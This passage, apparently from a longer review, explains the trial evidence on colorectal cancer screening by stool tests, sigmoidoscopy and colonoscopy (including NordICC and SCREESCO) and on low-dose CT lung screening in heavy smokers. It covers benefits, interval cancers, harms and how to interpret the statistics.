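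With that many colonoscopies, some cancers and adenomas were bound to be found by chance. One analysis that USPSTF describes attributed between a third and a half of the reduction in deaths to chance selection for colonoscopy, but the researchers who ran the trial disputed the analysis's assumptions. It is difficult to tell from this trial alone how much of the reduction came from the stool test and how much from giving so many people a colonoscopy.

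### Nottingham and Funen

Two European trials came closer to measuring the effect of the stool test itself. Researchers randomized about 150,000 people in Nottingham, England, and about 62,000 on the Danish island of Funen. In both trials, they invited one group to take a guaiac test every two years and did not rehydrate the slides, which meant that far fewer people needed a colonoscopy. In results published in 1996, colorectal cancer deaths were 15% lower among those invited in Nottingham after about eight years, and 18% lower on Funen after ten. *Fecal Occult Blood Tests Reduce Colorectal Cancer Mortality* (2007), an evidence summary for family doctors, puts the overall reduction from stool testing at 16%.

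These effects are about half the size of the result from annual testing in Minnesota, but chance colonoscopies may explain only part of the gap. The people tested annually in Minnesota were volunteers and were tested twice as often, whereas the European researchers invited ordinary residents and counted those who never returned a test.

The trials also differed in whether they prevented cancer. Kirchner, in *Tips from Other Journals*, summarises a later Minnesota analysis in which cancer was about 20% less common with annual testing and 17% less common with testing every two years. NEJM Journal Watch notes that the reduction has been attributed to more colonoscopies and the removal of more polyps (growths on the bowel lining, including adenomas). The 1996 results from Nottingham and Funen showed no fall in the number of cancers. *A systematic review of the effects of screening for colorectal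 cancer* (Towler, 1998) pooled four randomized trials with about 330,000 participants and found that screening shifted cancers towards earlier stages.

So the standard guaiac test saved lives mainly by finding cancers early, even though colorectal cancer has a precursor that doctors can remove. Finding precursors can add to the benefit, but these trials suggest that a stool-testing programme can succeed without finding many of them.

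### Cancers after a negative FIT

The Netherlands began sending FITs to people aged 55 to 75 in 2014, and about 72% of those invited take part. *Factors associated with interval colorectal cancer after negative FIT* (Breekveldt, Toes‐Zoutendijk and colleagues, 2022) matched the programme's records with the national cancer registry to count the interval cancers.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
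| People with a negative result | 2,153,582 | 703,895 |
| Cancers found by screening | 12,183 | 1,874 |
| Interval cancers | 2,256 | 675 |
| Interval cancers per 10,000 negative results | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Sensitivity, detection method | 84.4% | 73.5% |
| Sensitivity, proportional incidence method | 76.4% | 79.1% |

The two methods lead to different conclusions about whether the test got worse. The detection method divides the number of cancers found by screening by that number plus the number of interval cancers. In the first round, screening found cancers that had built up undetected for years, which made the test look better. Most of that backlog was gone by the second round, so the figure fell even though slightly fewer people with a negative result developed cancer.

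The proportional incidence method compares the number of interval cancers with the number of cancers expected without screening. In the first round there were 9.8 interval cancers per 10,000 people screened, compared with an expected 41.6, so the test missed about 24% of cancers, a sensitivity of about 76%. This method avoids the backlog problem but depends on projecting pre-2014 cancer rates forward. The small rise in the second round could be due to chance.

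Both methods leave out cancers that one FIT missed and the next one found, and nobody knows how many there were. Still, most of the estimates are close to the 79.6% that Ola and colleagues measured directly at the same cut-off, and the steady rate of interval cancers is good evidence that the test did not deteriorate.

The cancers that screening missed were more dangerous than those it found. In the first round, 28% of interval colon cancers had spread to distant organs (stage IV), compared with 7% of screen-detected ones. About half of the interval colon cancers were on the right side of the colon, farthest from the rectum, compared with 27% of screen-detected ones. Breekveldt and colleagues suggest that serrated lesions, which tend to bleed less than adenomas, are more common on that side, and that haemoglobin from there may break down before it leaves the body.

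A lower cut-off would have caught some of the interval cancers. People just under the cut-off, with 40 to 47 µg/g, had about a 1.1% chance of a cancer diagnosis within two years, compared with 0.06% for those with no measurable blood. But half of the interval cancers were in people with no measurable blood, whom no cut-off could have identified.

### A weaker test that more people accept

Colonoscopy finds far more adenomas than a stool test, but it requires emptying the bowel, and many people decline it. COLONPREV, a Spanish trial, compared the two as screening programmes by randomly assigning 57,404 people aged 50 to 69 to an invitation for a single colonoscopy or for a FIT every two years. *Effect of invitation to colonoscopy versus faecal immunochemical test screening* (Castells Garangou, Quintero and colleagues, 2025) reports the results after ten years.

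| | Invited to colonoscopy | Invited to FIT |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in any screening | 31.8% | 39.9% |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 55 | 60 |
| Risk of death from colorectal cancer | 0.22% | 0.24% |

An invitation to screening can only help people who act on it, so participation has to count as part of how well a screening test works. Suppose, using invented figures, that having a colonoscopy cut a person's risk of dying from bowel cancer by 50%, and that regular FITs cut it by 40%. If people who stayed away had the same underlying risk as those who took part, then at COLONPREV's participation rates each kind of invitation would reduce deaths by about 16%, because fewer people accepted colonoscopy than FIT. If 70% of people accepted either test, inviting them to colonoscopy would reduce deaths by 35%, and inviting them to FIT would reduce deaths by 28%.

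COLONPREV was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether one option is worse than another by more than a set margin. Castells Garangou and colleagues set this margin at 0.16 percentage points. That is generous when the risk in the colonoscopy group was only 0.22%, since a true risk about 70% higher with FIT would still fall within it. The result was more precise than the margin required, but the confidence interval still runs from a slightly lower risk with FIT to one 0.10 percentage points higher, which would mean nearly 50% more deaths.

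The trial does not show that the two tests are equally good for someone willing to have either, or that they would perform similarly in a country with high participation. Ten years may also be too short to see the full benefit of removing adenomas. Because everyone in the trial was invited to screening, it cannot show how many deaths either programme prevented.

### SCREESCO

The Swedish trial SCREESCO does have an unscreened group. Researchers randomly assigned 278,280 people aged 60 to an invitation for one colonoscopy, an invitation for two rounds of FIT, or usual care. Each FIT round used two stool samples and a low cut-off of 10 µg/g. Westerberg, Ludvigsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Colonoscopy and fecal immunochemical testing versus usual care* that 35% of those invited for colonoscopy had one, and 55% of those invited for FIT took at least one test.

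After a median of 4.8 years, the rate of early cancers (stages I and II) was 38% higher in the colonoscopy group than under usual care. It was 19% higher in the FIT group, though that difference could be due to chance. Any working test should find more early cancers, but overdiagnosis could also increase their number. A fall in late-stage cancers is better evidence, because it means fewer of the people invited had cancers that were hard to treat. The rate of late-stage cancers was 29% lower in the FIT group than under usual care (95% confidence interval 14% to 42%). It was 14% lower in the colonoscopy group, but that result was compatible with no effect.

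It is less clear whether FIT has started to reduce the total number of cancers. By the end of follow-up, an estimated 0.61% of the FIT group and 0.73% of its control group had been diagnosed. The original article gave very narrow confidence intervals for these figures, which made the difference look certain. In September, *Author Correction* (Westerberg, Ludvigsson and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with much wider ones, 0.54% to 0.68% and 0.67% to 0.79%, which overlap slightly. SCREESCO will follow participants until the end of 2030 before reporting deaths from colorectal cancer. Until then, the main reason to think FIT saves lives is that it is a more sensitive version of a test that does.

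### Harms

Almost all of the physical harm comes from the colonoscopy that follows a positive test. In SCREESCO, about 0.2% of screening colonoscopies led to a serious complication, including two perforations and 15 major bleeds across the trial. Westerberg and colleagues counted hospital diagnoses in everyone invited, including people who did not attend. Bleeding and bowel injuries were 12% more common in the FIT group than in its control group, or about 37 more people per 100,000 a year. Blood clots in the veins were also more common, possibly because people taking blood thinners are more likely to test positive and then stop their medication for the colonoscopy. Late-stage cancers fell by about 17 per 100,000 a year. A late-stage cancer is usually much worse than a bleed, so the balance probably favours screening, but the harms came first and mostly to people who did not have cancer.

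False alarms are common over decades of testing. USPSTF cites an estimate that someone who takes a guaiac test every year from age 50 to 75 has a 45% chance of at least one false positive. Garcia and colleagues want doctors and patients to know how many cancers stool tests miss, so that a negative result doesn't falsely reassure people with symptoms.

### When nobody follows up a positive result

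A stool test can't remove an adenoma or diagnose a cancer, so a positive result helps only people who then have a colonoscopy. People who test positive are much more likely to have cancer than those who test negative. In the first round of Dutch screening, doctors found cancer in 12,183 of the 149,129 people who tested positive, or about 1 in 12. Among those who tested negative, about 1 in 1,000 were diagnosed with cancer before the next round.

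Skipped colonoscopies reduce a programme's sensitivity just as a worse test would. If a fifth of people with cancer and a positive FIT skipped the colonoscopy, a programme whose test flags 80% of cancers would diagnose only 64%. On Ola and colleagues' figures, raising the Dutch cut-off from 47 to 80 µg/g would reduce sensitivity by less than that.

In the Catalan programme, 17 of the 93 cancers that appeared within 30 months of a screening test were in people who had not finished the screening process. Some had refused a colonoscopy, and others had an inconclusive stool test and did not repeat it. Garcia and colleagues don't give separate numbers for the two groups, but a more sensitive stool test would not have helped those who refused the colonoscopy.

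## Colorectal cancer, sigmoidoscopy and colonoscopy

A programme that starts with endoscopy loses fewer people between a positive test and treatment, because a doctor who sees an adenoma can usually remove it during the same examination. Endoscopy trials found fewer cancers among the people invited, as expected if removing precursors prevents cancer. There is good evidence that sigmoidoscopy, which examines only the lower bowel, reduces deaths, but the evidence for colonoscopy is still disputed.

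### From adenoma to cancer

Before an adenoma turns into cancer, it usually becomes advanced, meaning large or worrying under the microscope. There is little direct evidence for this sequence. Akwiwu, Klausch and colleagues (2022), in *A progressive three-state model to estimate time to cancer*, point out that doctors remove advanced adenomas when they find them, so nobody can ethically watch how long one takes to become malignant. *Adenoma to Colorectal Cancer Estimated Transition Rates Stratified by BMI Categories* mentions only one observational study of living people, from before the colonoscopy era. Researchers have otherwise relied on post-mortems and statistical models.

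Estimates of the share of adenomas that become cancer each year differ widely. *Analysis of population‐based colorectal cancer screening in Guangzhou, 2011‐2015* cites a figure of about 0.25%, while a model in *A case–cohort study for the disease natural history of adenoma–carcinoma* estimates 2.2%. That model also assumes that only about 3 in 1,000 people develop an adenoma each year, so a larger share of adenomas has to progress to account for the number of cancers.

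A rough calculation suggests that the truth lies in between. *Flexible sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* describes 14,947 Germans who had a screening colonoscopy. The most serious finding was an ordinary adenoma in 20.0% of them, an advanced adenoma in 10.3% and cancer in 1.4%. In the unscreened group of the British trial described below, about 0.2% of people were diagnosed with bowel cancer each year. If 30% of that group had adenomas, and nearly all the cancers came from those adenomas, then about 0.7% of people with an adenoma got cancer each year, or roughly one in eight over 20 years. This estimate is only accurate to an order of magnitude, because the two groups came from different countries and some of the cancers must have come from adenomas that formed later. But most people with an adenoma would clearly never get bowel cancer from it.

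Adenomas probably also progress at quite different rates, some fairly quickly and many hardly at all. *Personalized risk estimates of advanced neoplasia development* models people with a family history of the disease and estimates that 29% of those with an ordinary adenoma developed an advanced growth within five years, but only 37% within ten. If every adenoma progressed at the same steady rate, the ten-year figure would be close to 50%.

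### How endoscopy works

Sigmoidoscopy takes a few minutes, usually without sedation, and the patient has to empty only part of the bowel beforehand. The instrument reaches the distal third of the large bowel (the rectum and the part of the colon nearest to it), where most bowel cancers arise. Colonoscopy also covers the proximal colon, farther up, but the patient has to empty the whole bowel first. In either examination, the doctor can pass a wire loop through the instrument, cut off a growth and send it to a pathologist. People whose sigmoidoscopy shows worrying growths then have a colonoscopy.

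Doctors miss some adenomas, and some doctors miss many more than others. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* cites Polish data on the adenoma detection rate, the share of a doctor's screening colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with a rate under 11% were about 11 times as likely to have an interval cancer as patients of doctors with a rate of 20% or more. The size of the difference is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 87 times. Europe's professional society for endoscopy now sets a minimum rate of 25%.

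### The British sigmoidoscopy trial

Between 1994 and 1999, researchers asked people aged 55 to 64 in the United Kingdom whether they would attend a sigmoidoscopy if invited. They randomized about 170,000 who said yes, inviting a third for a single examination and keeping the rest as a control group. Of those invited, 71% attended. Wooldrage, Robbins and colleagues report the results after 21 years in *Long-term effects of once-only flexible sigmoidoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence*. By then, 3.18% of those invited had developed bowel cancer, compared with 4.16% of the control group, and 0.97% had died of it, compared with 1.33%. Screening prevented one cancer for about every 100 people invited, and one death for about every 280.

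The table shows where in the bowel the benefit arose.

| Part of the bowel | Change in cancers | Fewer cancers per 100,000 people a year | Change in deaths | Fewer deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −24% | 47 | −25% | 16 |
| Distal | −41% | 47 | −45% | 15 |
| Proximal | −2% | 1 | 0% | 0 |

Essentially all of the benefit was in the part of the bowel that the sigmoidoscope reaches, which is strong evidence that the examination itself prevented the cancers. The proximal colon, which the sigmoidoscope does not reach, serves as a second control within the same people. If the invitation had prompted people to eat better or see a doctor sooner, or if the invited group had been healthier from the start, they should have had fewer cancers there too.

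Since early detection alone doesn't reduce the number of cases, the fall also shows that doctors removed growths that would have become cancer.

The proximal result is harder to interpret than it looks. *Association of distal adenoma and hyperplastic polyp characteristics* points out that people with high-risk growths in the sigmoidoscopy trials went on to have a colonoscopy, which should have prevented some proximal cancers too. There may have been too few of these people to affect the total number of proximal cancers, or removing adenomas may work less well in the proximal colon.

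*Long term effects of once-only flexible sigmoidoscopy screening after 17 years* reports that protection against cancer became visible only after five years, as expected if adenomas progress slowly. Screening at first raises the number of cancers diagnosed, because it finds some that would otherwise have been diagnosed later. The total falls below that of the control group only once screening has prevented enough cancers. The number of people screened to prevent one cancer was 191 after 11 years and 98 after 17.

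Because the trial included only people who had said they would attend, its results overstate what a health service would achieve by inviting everyone.

### Men and women in Norway

The Norwegian trial NORCCAP invited people straight from the population register. Between 1999 and 2001, researchers offered a single sigmoidoscopy to about 20,500 people aged 50 to 64, and also offered half of them a stool test. They compared this group with about 78,000 people who received no offer. *Twenty-Three–Year Benefits of Sigmoidoscopy Screening for Colorectal Cancer* (2026) gives separate results for men and women.

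| | Invited | Not invited | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, bowel cancer | 4.3% | 6.0% | −1.7 (−2.2 to −1.2) |
| Women, bowel cancer | 4.2% | 4.7% | −0.5 (−1.0 to −0.01) |
| Men, death from bowel cancer | 1.4% | 2.2% | −0.8 (−1.1 to −0.5) |
| Women, death from bowel cancer | 1.3% | 1.4% | −0.1 (−0.3 to 0.1) |

Deaths fell clearly only in men. *One sigmoidoscopy proves protective against colon cancer* (epocrates, 2026), a synopsis for doctors, gives two likely reasons, though neither fully explains the difference. Women had more proximal cancers, which a sigmoidoscope can't reach, and men more often had distal growths that led to a full colonoscopy. Attendance doesn't explain the difference, since it was higher among women (65%) than men (61%).

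Women probably benefit somewhat. The interval for deaths among women includes a reduction of 0.3 percentage points, or about a fifth of their risk. In the British trial, cancers fell by 14% in women and 30% in men. *Evolution of colorectal cancer screening technologies and health economic evaluation* cites a pooled analysis of four sigmoidoscopy trials in which cancers fell by 16% in women and 25% in men over 15 years, and deaths fell by 20% in both sexes combined.

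In NORCCAP, invited men had an especially low rate of death from bowel cancer, compared with uninvited men, two to five years after screening and again after nine to twelve years. The first dip is consistent with early treatment of existing cancers, and the second with the removal of adenomas that would have taken about a decade to become cancer and kill.

### Separating prevention from early detection

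Trials normally report one total for cancer cases, which combines cancers that arose after screening with cancers that were already present and that no examination could have prevented. *Early-detection and prevention effects of screening sigmoidoscopy*, by Brenner, Holland-Letz and colleagues, gives a method for separating the two using published totals. The table applies the method to the British trial after 11.2 years, when 1,818 of the 112,939 people in the control group had been diagnosed with bowel cancer.

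| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers expected among the 57,099 people invited | 57,099 × (1,818 ÷ 112,939) | 919 |
| Cancers prevented | 919 − 706 observed | 213 |
| Cancers expected among those who attended | 445 observed + 213 prevented | 658 |
| Share of expected cancers prevented | 213 ÷ 658 | 32% |
| Share found early, at the screening itself | 140 ÷ 658 | 21% |

The first step depends on randomization, which should have given both groups the same underlying risk. The third assumes that screening can prevent cancer only in people who attend. The calculation never compares attenders with non-attenders, so it doesn't matter whether attenders were healthier. This is its main advantage over a direct comparison of screened and unscreened people.

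The examination prevented about a third of the cancers that attenders would have had and found another fifth early. The remaining 305, nearly half, were neither prevented nor found early, and many of them were presumably in the proximal colon. For distal cancers alone, screening prevented 50% and found 29% early. After 21 years, the share prevented across the whole bowel was still 32%, but the share found early had fallen to 9%, because the total grew while the number found early stayed at 140.

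"Found early" is a generous description because it includes every cancer detected at screening, even the few already at an advanced stage, and because finding a cancer sooner doesn't always change the outcome. The method also understates prevention if some of the 140 would never have caused symptoms, because those harmless cancers add to the observed count. Brenner and colleagues acknowledge that adding the two shares gives only a crude summary of the benefit. Still, prevention accounted for more of the effect than early detection did. The European trials of the guaiac stool test, by contrast, had shown no fall in the number of cancers.

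Brenner's group has argued that counting cancers already present at the start of a trial makes endoscopy look weaker than it is. Piccininni, Didelez and Stensrud (2025), in *Choosing a sensible contrast makes “prevalence bias” irrelevant in screening colonoscopy trials*, reply that this depends on which measure one uses. They take the 10-year results of the colonoscopy trial NordICC, in which 0.98% of those invited and 1.20% of the control group had bowel cancer, a relative reduction of 18%. If 0.52% of each group already had cancer at the start, removing them leaves 0.46% and 0.68%, and the relative reduction becomes 32%. The difference is 0.22 percentage points either way, so the number of cancers avoided doesn't change. A health service needs that number when deciding what to fund, whereas Brenner's percentage shows an individual how much of the preventable risk an examination removes.

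### NordICC

Doctors expected more from colonoscopy than from sigmoidoscopy because colonoscopy examines the whole bowel. *Looking at randomized trials with the critical eyes of epidemiologists* (Brenner, Heisser and Hoffmeister, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of observational studies that associated screening colonoscopy with nearly 70% fewer cases of bowel cancer and deaths from it. But people who choose to have a colonoscopy may differ from those who don't, and until 2022 no randomized trial had reported its long-term effects.

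The NordICC trial drew people aged 55 to 64 from population registers in Norway, Poland and Sweden between 2009 and 2014. It invited one third for a single colonoscopy and offered the others no screening. *Long-term effects of colonoscopy screening on colorectal cancer incidence and mortality* (Kaminski, Kalager and Loberg, 2026) reports on 84,583 of them after 13 years. Only 42% of those invited had the colonoscopy, with uptake ranging from 33% in Poland to 61% in Norway.

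| | Invited | Not invited | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Estimated risk ratio if everyone had attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer | 1.46% | 1.80% | 0.81 (0.71 to 0.90) | 0.55 (0.33 to 0.81) |
| Death from bowel cancer | 0.41% | 0.47% | 0.88 (0.68 to 1.08) | 0.70 (0.26 to 1.25) |

The last column comes from a per-protocol analysis, which estimates the effect of the colonoscopy itself. In essence, the researchers attributed the whole difference between the groups to the 42% who attended. Dividing the difference of 0.34 percentage points by 0.42 gives about 0.8 points, which would lower the risk of cancer from 1.80% to 1.00%.

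Colonoscopy therefore prevented cancer. The American Gastroenterological Association's news report *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years* says that preventing one case took 294 invitations, or about 125 actual colonoscopies. It also says that screening detected about 60 cancers, 16% of those in the invited group, and that 65 more appeared later among people who had attended. Applying Brenner's steps to these numbers suggests that colonoscopy prevented roughly 39% of the cancers attenders would otherwise have had and found another 29% early.

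Colonoscopy can reach the whole bowel, but it still seemed to work better at the distal end. Among those invited, distal cancers were 21% less common and proximal cancers 9% less common, and the proximal result was compatible with no effect. This makes it more plausible that proximal growths are harder to find or remove completely. Flat serrated lesions may be part of the reason.

### Why deaths did not clearly fall

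NordICC could have missed a worthwhile reduction in deaths. There were 106 deaths from bowel cancer in the invited group and 236 in the control group, which was twice as large. With so few deaths, the reduction had to be about 20% to be statistically significant. Suppose colonoscopy cut the risk of death from bowel cancer by 40% for people who had one. If attenders and non-attenders had the same underlying risk, inviting people would cut these deaths by only 17% at 42% attendance, and the result would probably not have been significant. Aasma Shaukat, who led the 30-year follow-up of the Minnesota stool-test trial, told AGA that NordICC had too little statistical power to settle the effect on deaths and needs longer follow-up.

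The length of follow-up may matter as much as the number of participants. In *Effects of Screening Colonoscopy on Colorectal Cancer Mortality*, Brenner, Sergeev and colleagues (2025) found that deaths in NORCCAP's two groups began to diverge only after 9.5 years. The gap was about 0.05 percentage points at 10 years and about four times that at 12. On this view, NordICC's 10-year report in 2022, with 10% fewer deaths among those invited, came too early to show the full effect.

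The 13-year results give this argument limited support. The gap in deaths grew from 0.03 to 0.06 percentage points, but the relative reduction rose only from 10% to 12%. Scaling NORCCAP's 12-year gap down for NordICC's lower attendance gives about 0.13 points, roughly twice what NordICC observed. Chance could explain the shortfall, since the confidence interval includes a gap of about 0.15.

Brenner and colleagues also argued that cancer registries report cases about two years late, and that this delay had hidden more cases in the trial's control group. They estimated that, with a two-year delay, the true difference in cancers at 10 years would be 0.44 percentage points instead of the reported 0.22. That now looks unlikely, because the difference was still only 0.34 points at 13 years, when the registries had had time to catch up on the first decade.

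Another of their objections is harder to dismiss. After randomization, the NordICC investigators removed people who turned out to have had bowel cancer already, 0.29% of the control group but only 0.20% of the invited group. Some people with an earlier cancer may therefore have remained in the invited group and made screening look worse. Brenner and colleagues also estimated from national surveys that 20–40% of people this age had had a colonoscopy for any reason in the past decade, which would protect some of the control group. According to AGA, the NordICC investigators found from Norwegian and Polish registry data that people in the control group had very little screening on their own initiative. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because colonoscopies to investigate symptoms can also remove adenomas.

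*Contrasts in colorectal cancer incidence and mortality in screening trials* (Meester, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared NordICC with the four sigmoidoscopy trials 10 years after each began. Two of the sigmoidoscopy trials also had no significant reduction in deaths by then. But NordICC was the only trial in which more people died of bowel cancer in the invited group than in the control group during the first seven years. In an American sigmoidoscopy trial, finding cancers early had already reduced deaths by the second year. Neither low attendance nor short follow-up explains the excess in NordICC. It could be chance, but nobody has published an analysis of individual cases that would explain it.

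### Better treatment

The NordICC investigators suggest that treatment improved while the trial was running. When they designed it, they expected 0.82% of the control group to die of bowel cancer, but only 0.47% did. About as many people developed bowel cancer as they had forecast, so the cancers must have become less deadly. About a quarter of the people in the control group who developed bowel cancer had died of it by 13 years, compared with nearly half under the original assumptions.

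Better treatment leaves fewer deaths for screening to prevent. In 1,000 unscreened people like those in NordICC, about 18 would get bowel cancer in 13 years. At the death rate the trial's planners expected, about 8 of the 1,000 would die of it. If screening prevented a fifth of the cancers, and those cancers were as deadly as the rest, it would prevent 1.6 deaths. At the observed death rate, fewer than 5 would die, and the same screening would prevent 0.9 deaths. Saving one life would then take nearly twice as many invitations, even though screening would prevent just as many cancers.

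In this example, though, screening still reduces deaths by a fifth in relative terms. Better treatment can therefore explain why the absolute benefit is small and why the trial had too few deaths to measure it. But it can explain why deaths fell by only 12% when cancers fell by 19% only if screening mostly prevents cancers that doctors could now cure anyway. That is possible, because the slow-growing tumours that screening catches best also tend to be less deadly. This explanation may be unnecessary, however, since the difference between 12% and 19% is well within the range of chance. There is still plenty to gain from early detection. Brenner and colleagues put five-year survival at more than 90% for bowel cancers that haven't spread and below 20% for those that have reached distant organs.

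The investigators have become pessimistic about whether screening reduces deaths. Oslo University Hospital's *European trial led by Michael Bretthauer fast-tracked in the The Lancet* describes the hope of a benefit with longer follow-up as "not substantiated". It also states that screening did not reduce deaths, which is a stronger claim than the data support, because the results are compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to an 8% increase.

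Colonoscopy probably prevents some deaths, since it covers everything that sigmoidoscopy covers, and sigmoidoscopy reduced deaths in large trials. But those trials recruited people in the 1990s and early 2000s, when bowel cancer was deadlier, so their results can't show how many lives colonoscopy saves now. If NordICC's best estimate is right, preventing one death within 13 years takes about 1,700 invitations, or 700 colonoscopies. Shaukat, in a commentary quoted by AGA, asks whether a health service could make better use of the resources needed for that many procedures. The investigators answer that preventing cancer might be enough to justify screening. That is reasonable, since a person who avoids bowel cancer also avoids surgery and perhaps chemotherapy, but doctors have usually made a different case for colonoscopy.

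### Bleeding, perforation and needless removals

*The risk of bleeding and perforation from sigmoidoscopy or colonoscopy* (Kindt, Martiny and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies of the physical harms of bowel screening. The table shows the number of severe events within 30 days per 100,000 people screened. The figure for perforation after sigmoidoscopy is an exception because it includes perforations of any severity.

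| Examination | Bleeding | Perforation |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidoscopy | 8 | 4 |
| Colonoscopy as the first test | 68 | 53 |
| Colonoscopy after a positive FIT | 229 | 88 |

Colonoscopy after a positive stool test is probably riskier because these patients have more growths to remove. Kindt and colleagues rated all the evidence as very low in quality and think it understates the harm, because many studies made little effort to look for complications. *Screening for colorectal cancer*, by the Austrian National Committee for Cancer Screening, cites another review's figures of 175 major bleeds and 57 perforations per 100,000 colonoscopies. Bretthauer's *Long-term colorectal cancer incidence and mortality after screening colonoscopy* reports 15 cases of bleeding after polyp removal among nearly 12,000 people examined in NordICC, with no perforations and no deaths from screening within 30 days.

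Based on NordICC's figures, 100,000 screening colonoscopies would prevent about 800 cancers over 13 years. Even at the higher complication rates, they would cause around 230 major bleeds and perforations, most of which are less serious than cancer. The margin of benefit over harm is narrower when these complications are compared with the roughly 140 deaths that the colonoscopies might prevent.

Doctors also remove many adenomas that would have done no harm. If 30% of people examined have one, as in the German group, about 38 people have adenomas removed for every cancer prevented within 13 years. As with high-grade cervical lesions, doctors can't tell which adenomas are dangerous, but they can remove nearly all of them because removal is quick and usually safe. Some patients then need further colonoscopies to check for new growths, and each carries the same risks as the first.

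## Lung cancer and low-dose CT in heavy smokers

A doctor who finds an adenoma during a colonoscopy can remove it before it turns into cancer. By contrast, most of the dangerous growths that low-dose CT shows in the lungs are already cancer, but many are still small enough for surgery to cure. Lung screening therefore reduces deaths from lung cancer through earlier treatment, without reducing the number of people who get the disease.

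### Nodules and tumours

A nodule is a small spot on a lung scan that looks denser than the tissue around it. Most are harmless, often scars from old infections or small lymph nodes, but an early cancer can look much the same. According to *What is the balance of benefits and harms for lung cancer screening*, scans show nodules in about half of the people screened.

*Pulmonary nodules and CT screening* describes two early American projects with contrasting results. In a 1999 pilot, the Mayo Lung Project, CT showed nodules in 74% of participants and cancer in 4%. The researchers saw no significant effect on deaths compared with an earlier X-ray study, and suspected that some of the cancers were harmless. The Early Lung Cancer Action Project counted only nodules of at least 5 mm, so just 13% of people had a positive first scan. About 85% of the cancers it found were at stage I, before any spread,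 and those patients had an estimated ten-year survival of 88%. Lead time and overdiagnosis could have produced a survival rate that high even if the scans had saved nobody.

Early lung cancer seldom causes symptoms, so without screening most patients learn of it late. IQWiG's *Lung cancer screening with low-dose computed tomography* (2020), a review by the institute that assesses treatments for Germany's public health insurers, reports that about three-quarters of German patients are at stage III or IV when diagnosed. Only 15% of men and 21% of women survive five years.

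A high-grade cervical lesion or an adenoma usually takes years to become able to invade other tissue, and most never do. A lung cancer visible on a CT scan can generally do so already, so the time left to cure it depends on how fast it grows and spreads. A tumour 5 mm across that doubles in volume every 120 days would reach 30 mm in about two and a half years. One that doubles every 400 days would take about eight and a half years.

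Small-cell lung cancer, which accounts for about one case in seven, tends to spread while it is still small. In the American trial described below, 54% of small-cell cancers in the CT group were at stage IV, the same share as in the X-ray group. *Screening for lung cancer with computed tomography* gives non-small-cell cancer as the main target of screening because it is more common and progresses more slowly.

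### The American trial

The National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) enrolled 53,454 people at 33 American medical centres between 2002 and 2004. They were 55 to 74 years old, had smoked at least 30 pack-years, and either still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. A pack-year is one pack of 20 cigarettes a day for a year, so two packs a day for 15 years is 30 pack-years. Researchers randomly assigned participants to three annual CT scans or three annual chest X-rays. They chose X-rays as the comparison because another trial was still testing whether X-ray screening saved lives. It turned out not to, so the control group probably fared about as well as it would have with no screening.

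| | CT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 24.2% | 6.9% |
| Positive tests that were false alarms | 96.4% | 94.5% |
| Cancers found by screening | 649 | 279 |
| Cancers found after a negative test | 44 | 137 |
| Stage IV cancers in the whole group | 226 | 335 |
| Deaths from lung cancer | 356 | 443 |

The lung cancer death rate was 20% lower in the CT group (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 26.7%). The fall in stage IV cancers supports this result, because overdiagnosis could not have caused that fall.

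CT was much less specific than the stool tests. *Results of Initial Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening for Lung Cancer* (2013) reported a sensitivity of 93.8% and a specificity of 73.4% in the first round. FIT has a specificity of about 94% at the cut-off used in Australia, Italy and Denmark. The trial's radiologists counted any nodule of 4 mm or more as positive unless it contained calcium, which is usually a sign of an old scar. Over three rounds, 39% of the CT group had at least one positive scan.

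Few people with false alarms had an operation, because doctors usually followed up a positive scan with more imaging. Of 17,053 positive results that turned out not to be cancer, 457 led to an invasive procedure. Surgeons operated in 164 of these cases, and in the rest doctors took a sample through a needle or passed a camera into the airways. Twelve of the false alarms ended in a major complication, compared with 75 among the 649 people whose positive scan led to a diagnosis of cancer.

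Most of the serious physical harm from follow-up happened to people who had cancer, many of whom needed surgery anyway. Sixteen people in the CT group died within 60 days of an invasive procedure, and six of them did not have lung cancer. The researchers could not tell whether the procedures caused these deaths.

CT also showed a significant abnormality other than suspected lung cancer in 7.5% of scans, and nobody knows whether finding these helped or harmed people. Each scan gave a radiation dose of about 1.5 millisieverts, less than a fifth of the dose from an ordinary chest CT. Any cancers caused by that radiation would appear too late for the trial to count them.

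### Twelve years later

A few years of follow-up can't show whether screening prevented deaths or only postponed them. In *Lung Cancer Incidence and Mortality with Extended Follow-up* (2019), the NLST researchers used cancer and death registries to extend follow-up to a median of 12.3 years. By then, lung cancer had killed 1,147 people in the CT group and 1,236 in the X-ray group. That is 3.3 fewer deaths per 1,000 people, or one death prevented for every 303 people screened with CT. The original estimate was one in 320.

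Over the same period, the relative reduction in deaths shrank from 20% to 8%. After six and a half years, there had been 457 deaths in the CT group and 550 in the X-ray group, a gap of 93. The groups then had almost equal numbers of further deaths, 690 and 686, presumably many of them from cancers that arose too late for the scans to catch. These later deaths left the gap almost unchanged but made it a smaller percentage of the total, so the fall to 8% doesn't mean that the benefit wore off. A programme that kept scanning people should prevent a larger share of deaths than three scans did.

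The later deaths also made the difference in lung cancer mortality less certain. The confidence interval runs from 0.2 more deaths per 1,000 people with CT to 6.8 fewer. Total deaths were at first significantly lower in the CT group, which is rare in a screening trial. After the longer follow-up, the gap was still a little over 4 per 1,000 but no longer statistically significant. Lung cancer had accounted for only about 60% of the early gap. CT has no obvious way of preventing most other deaths, so chance probably contributed to the rest.

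Finding a cancer early did not always change its course. The CT group had 140 fewer deaths than the X-ray group from cancers diagnosed at stage IV, but 31 more from cancers diagnosed at stages I to III and 20 more from cancers of unknown stage, which together offset more than a third of that reduction. Some tumours had probably already spread when the scan found them, but with too few cells elsewhere in the body for doctors to detect.

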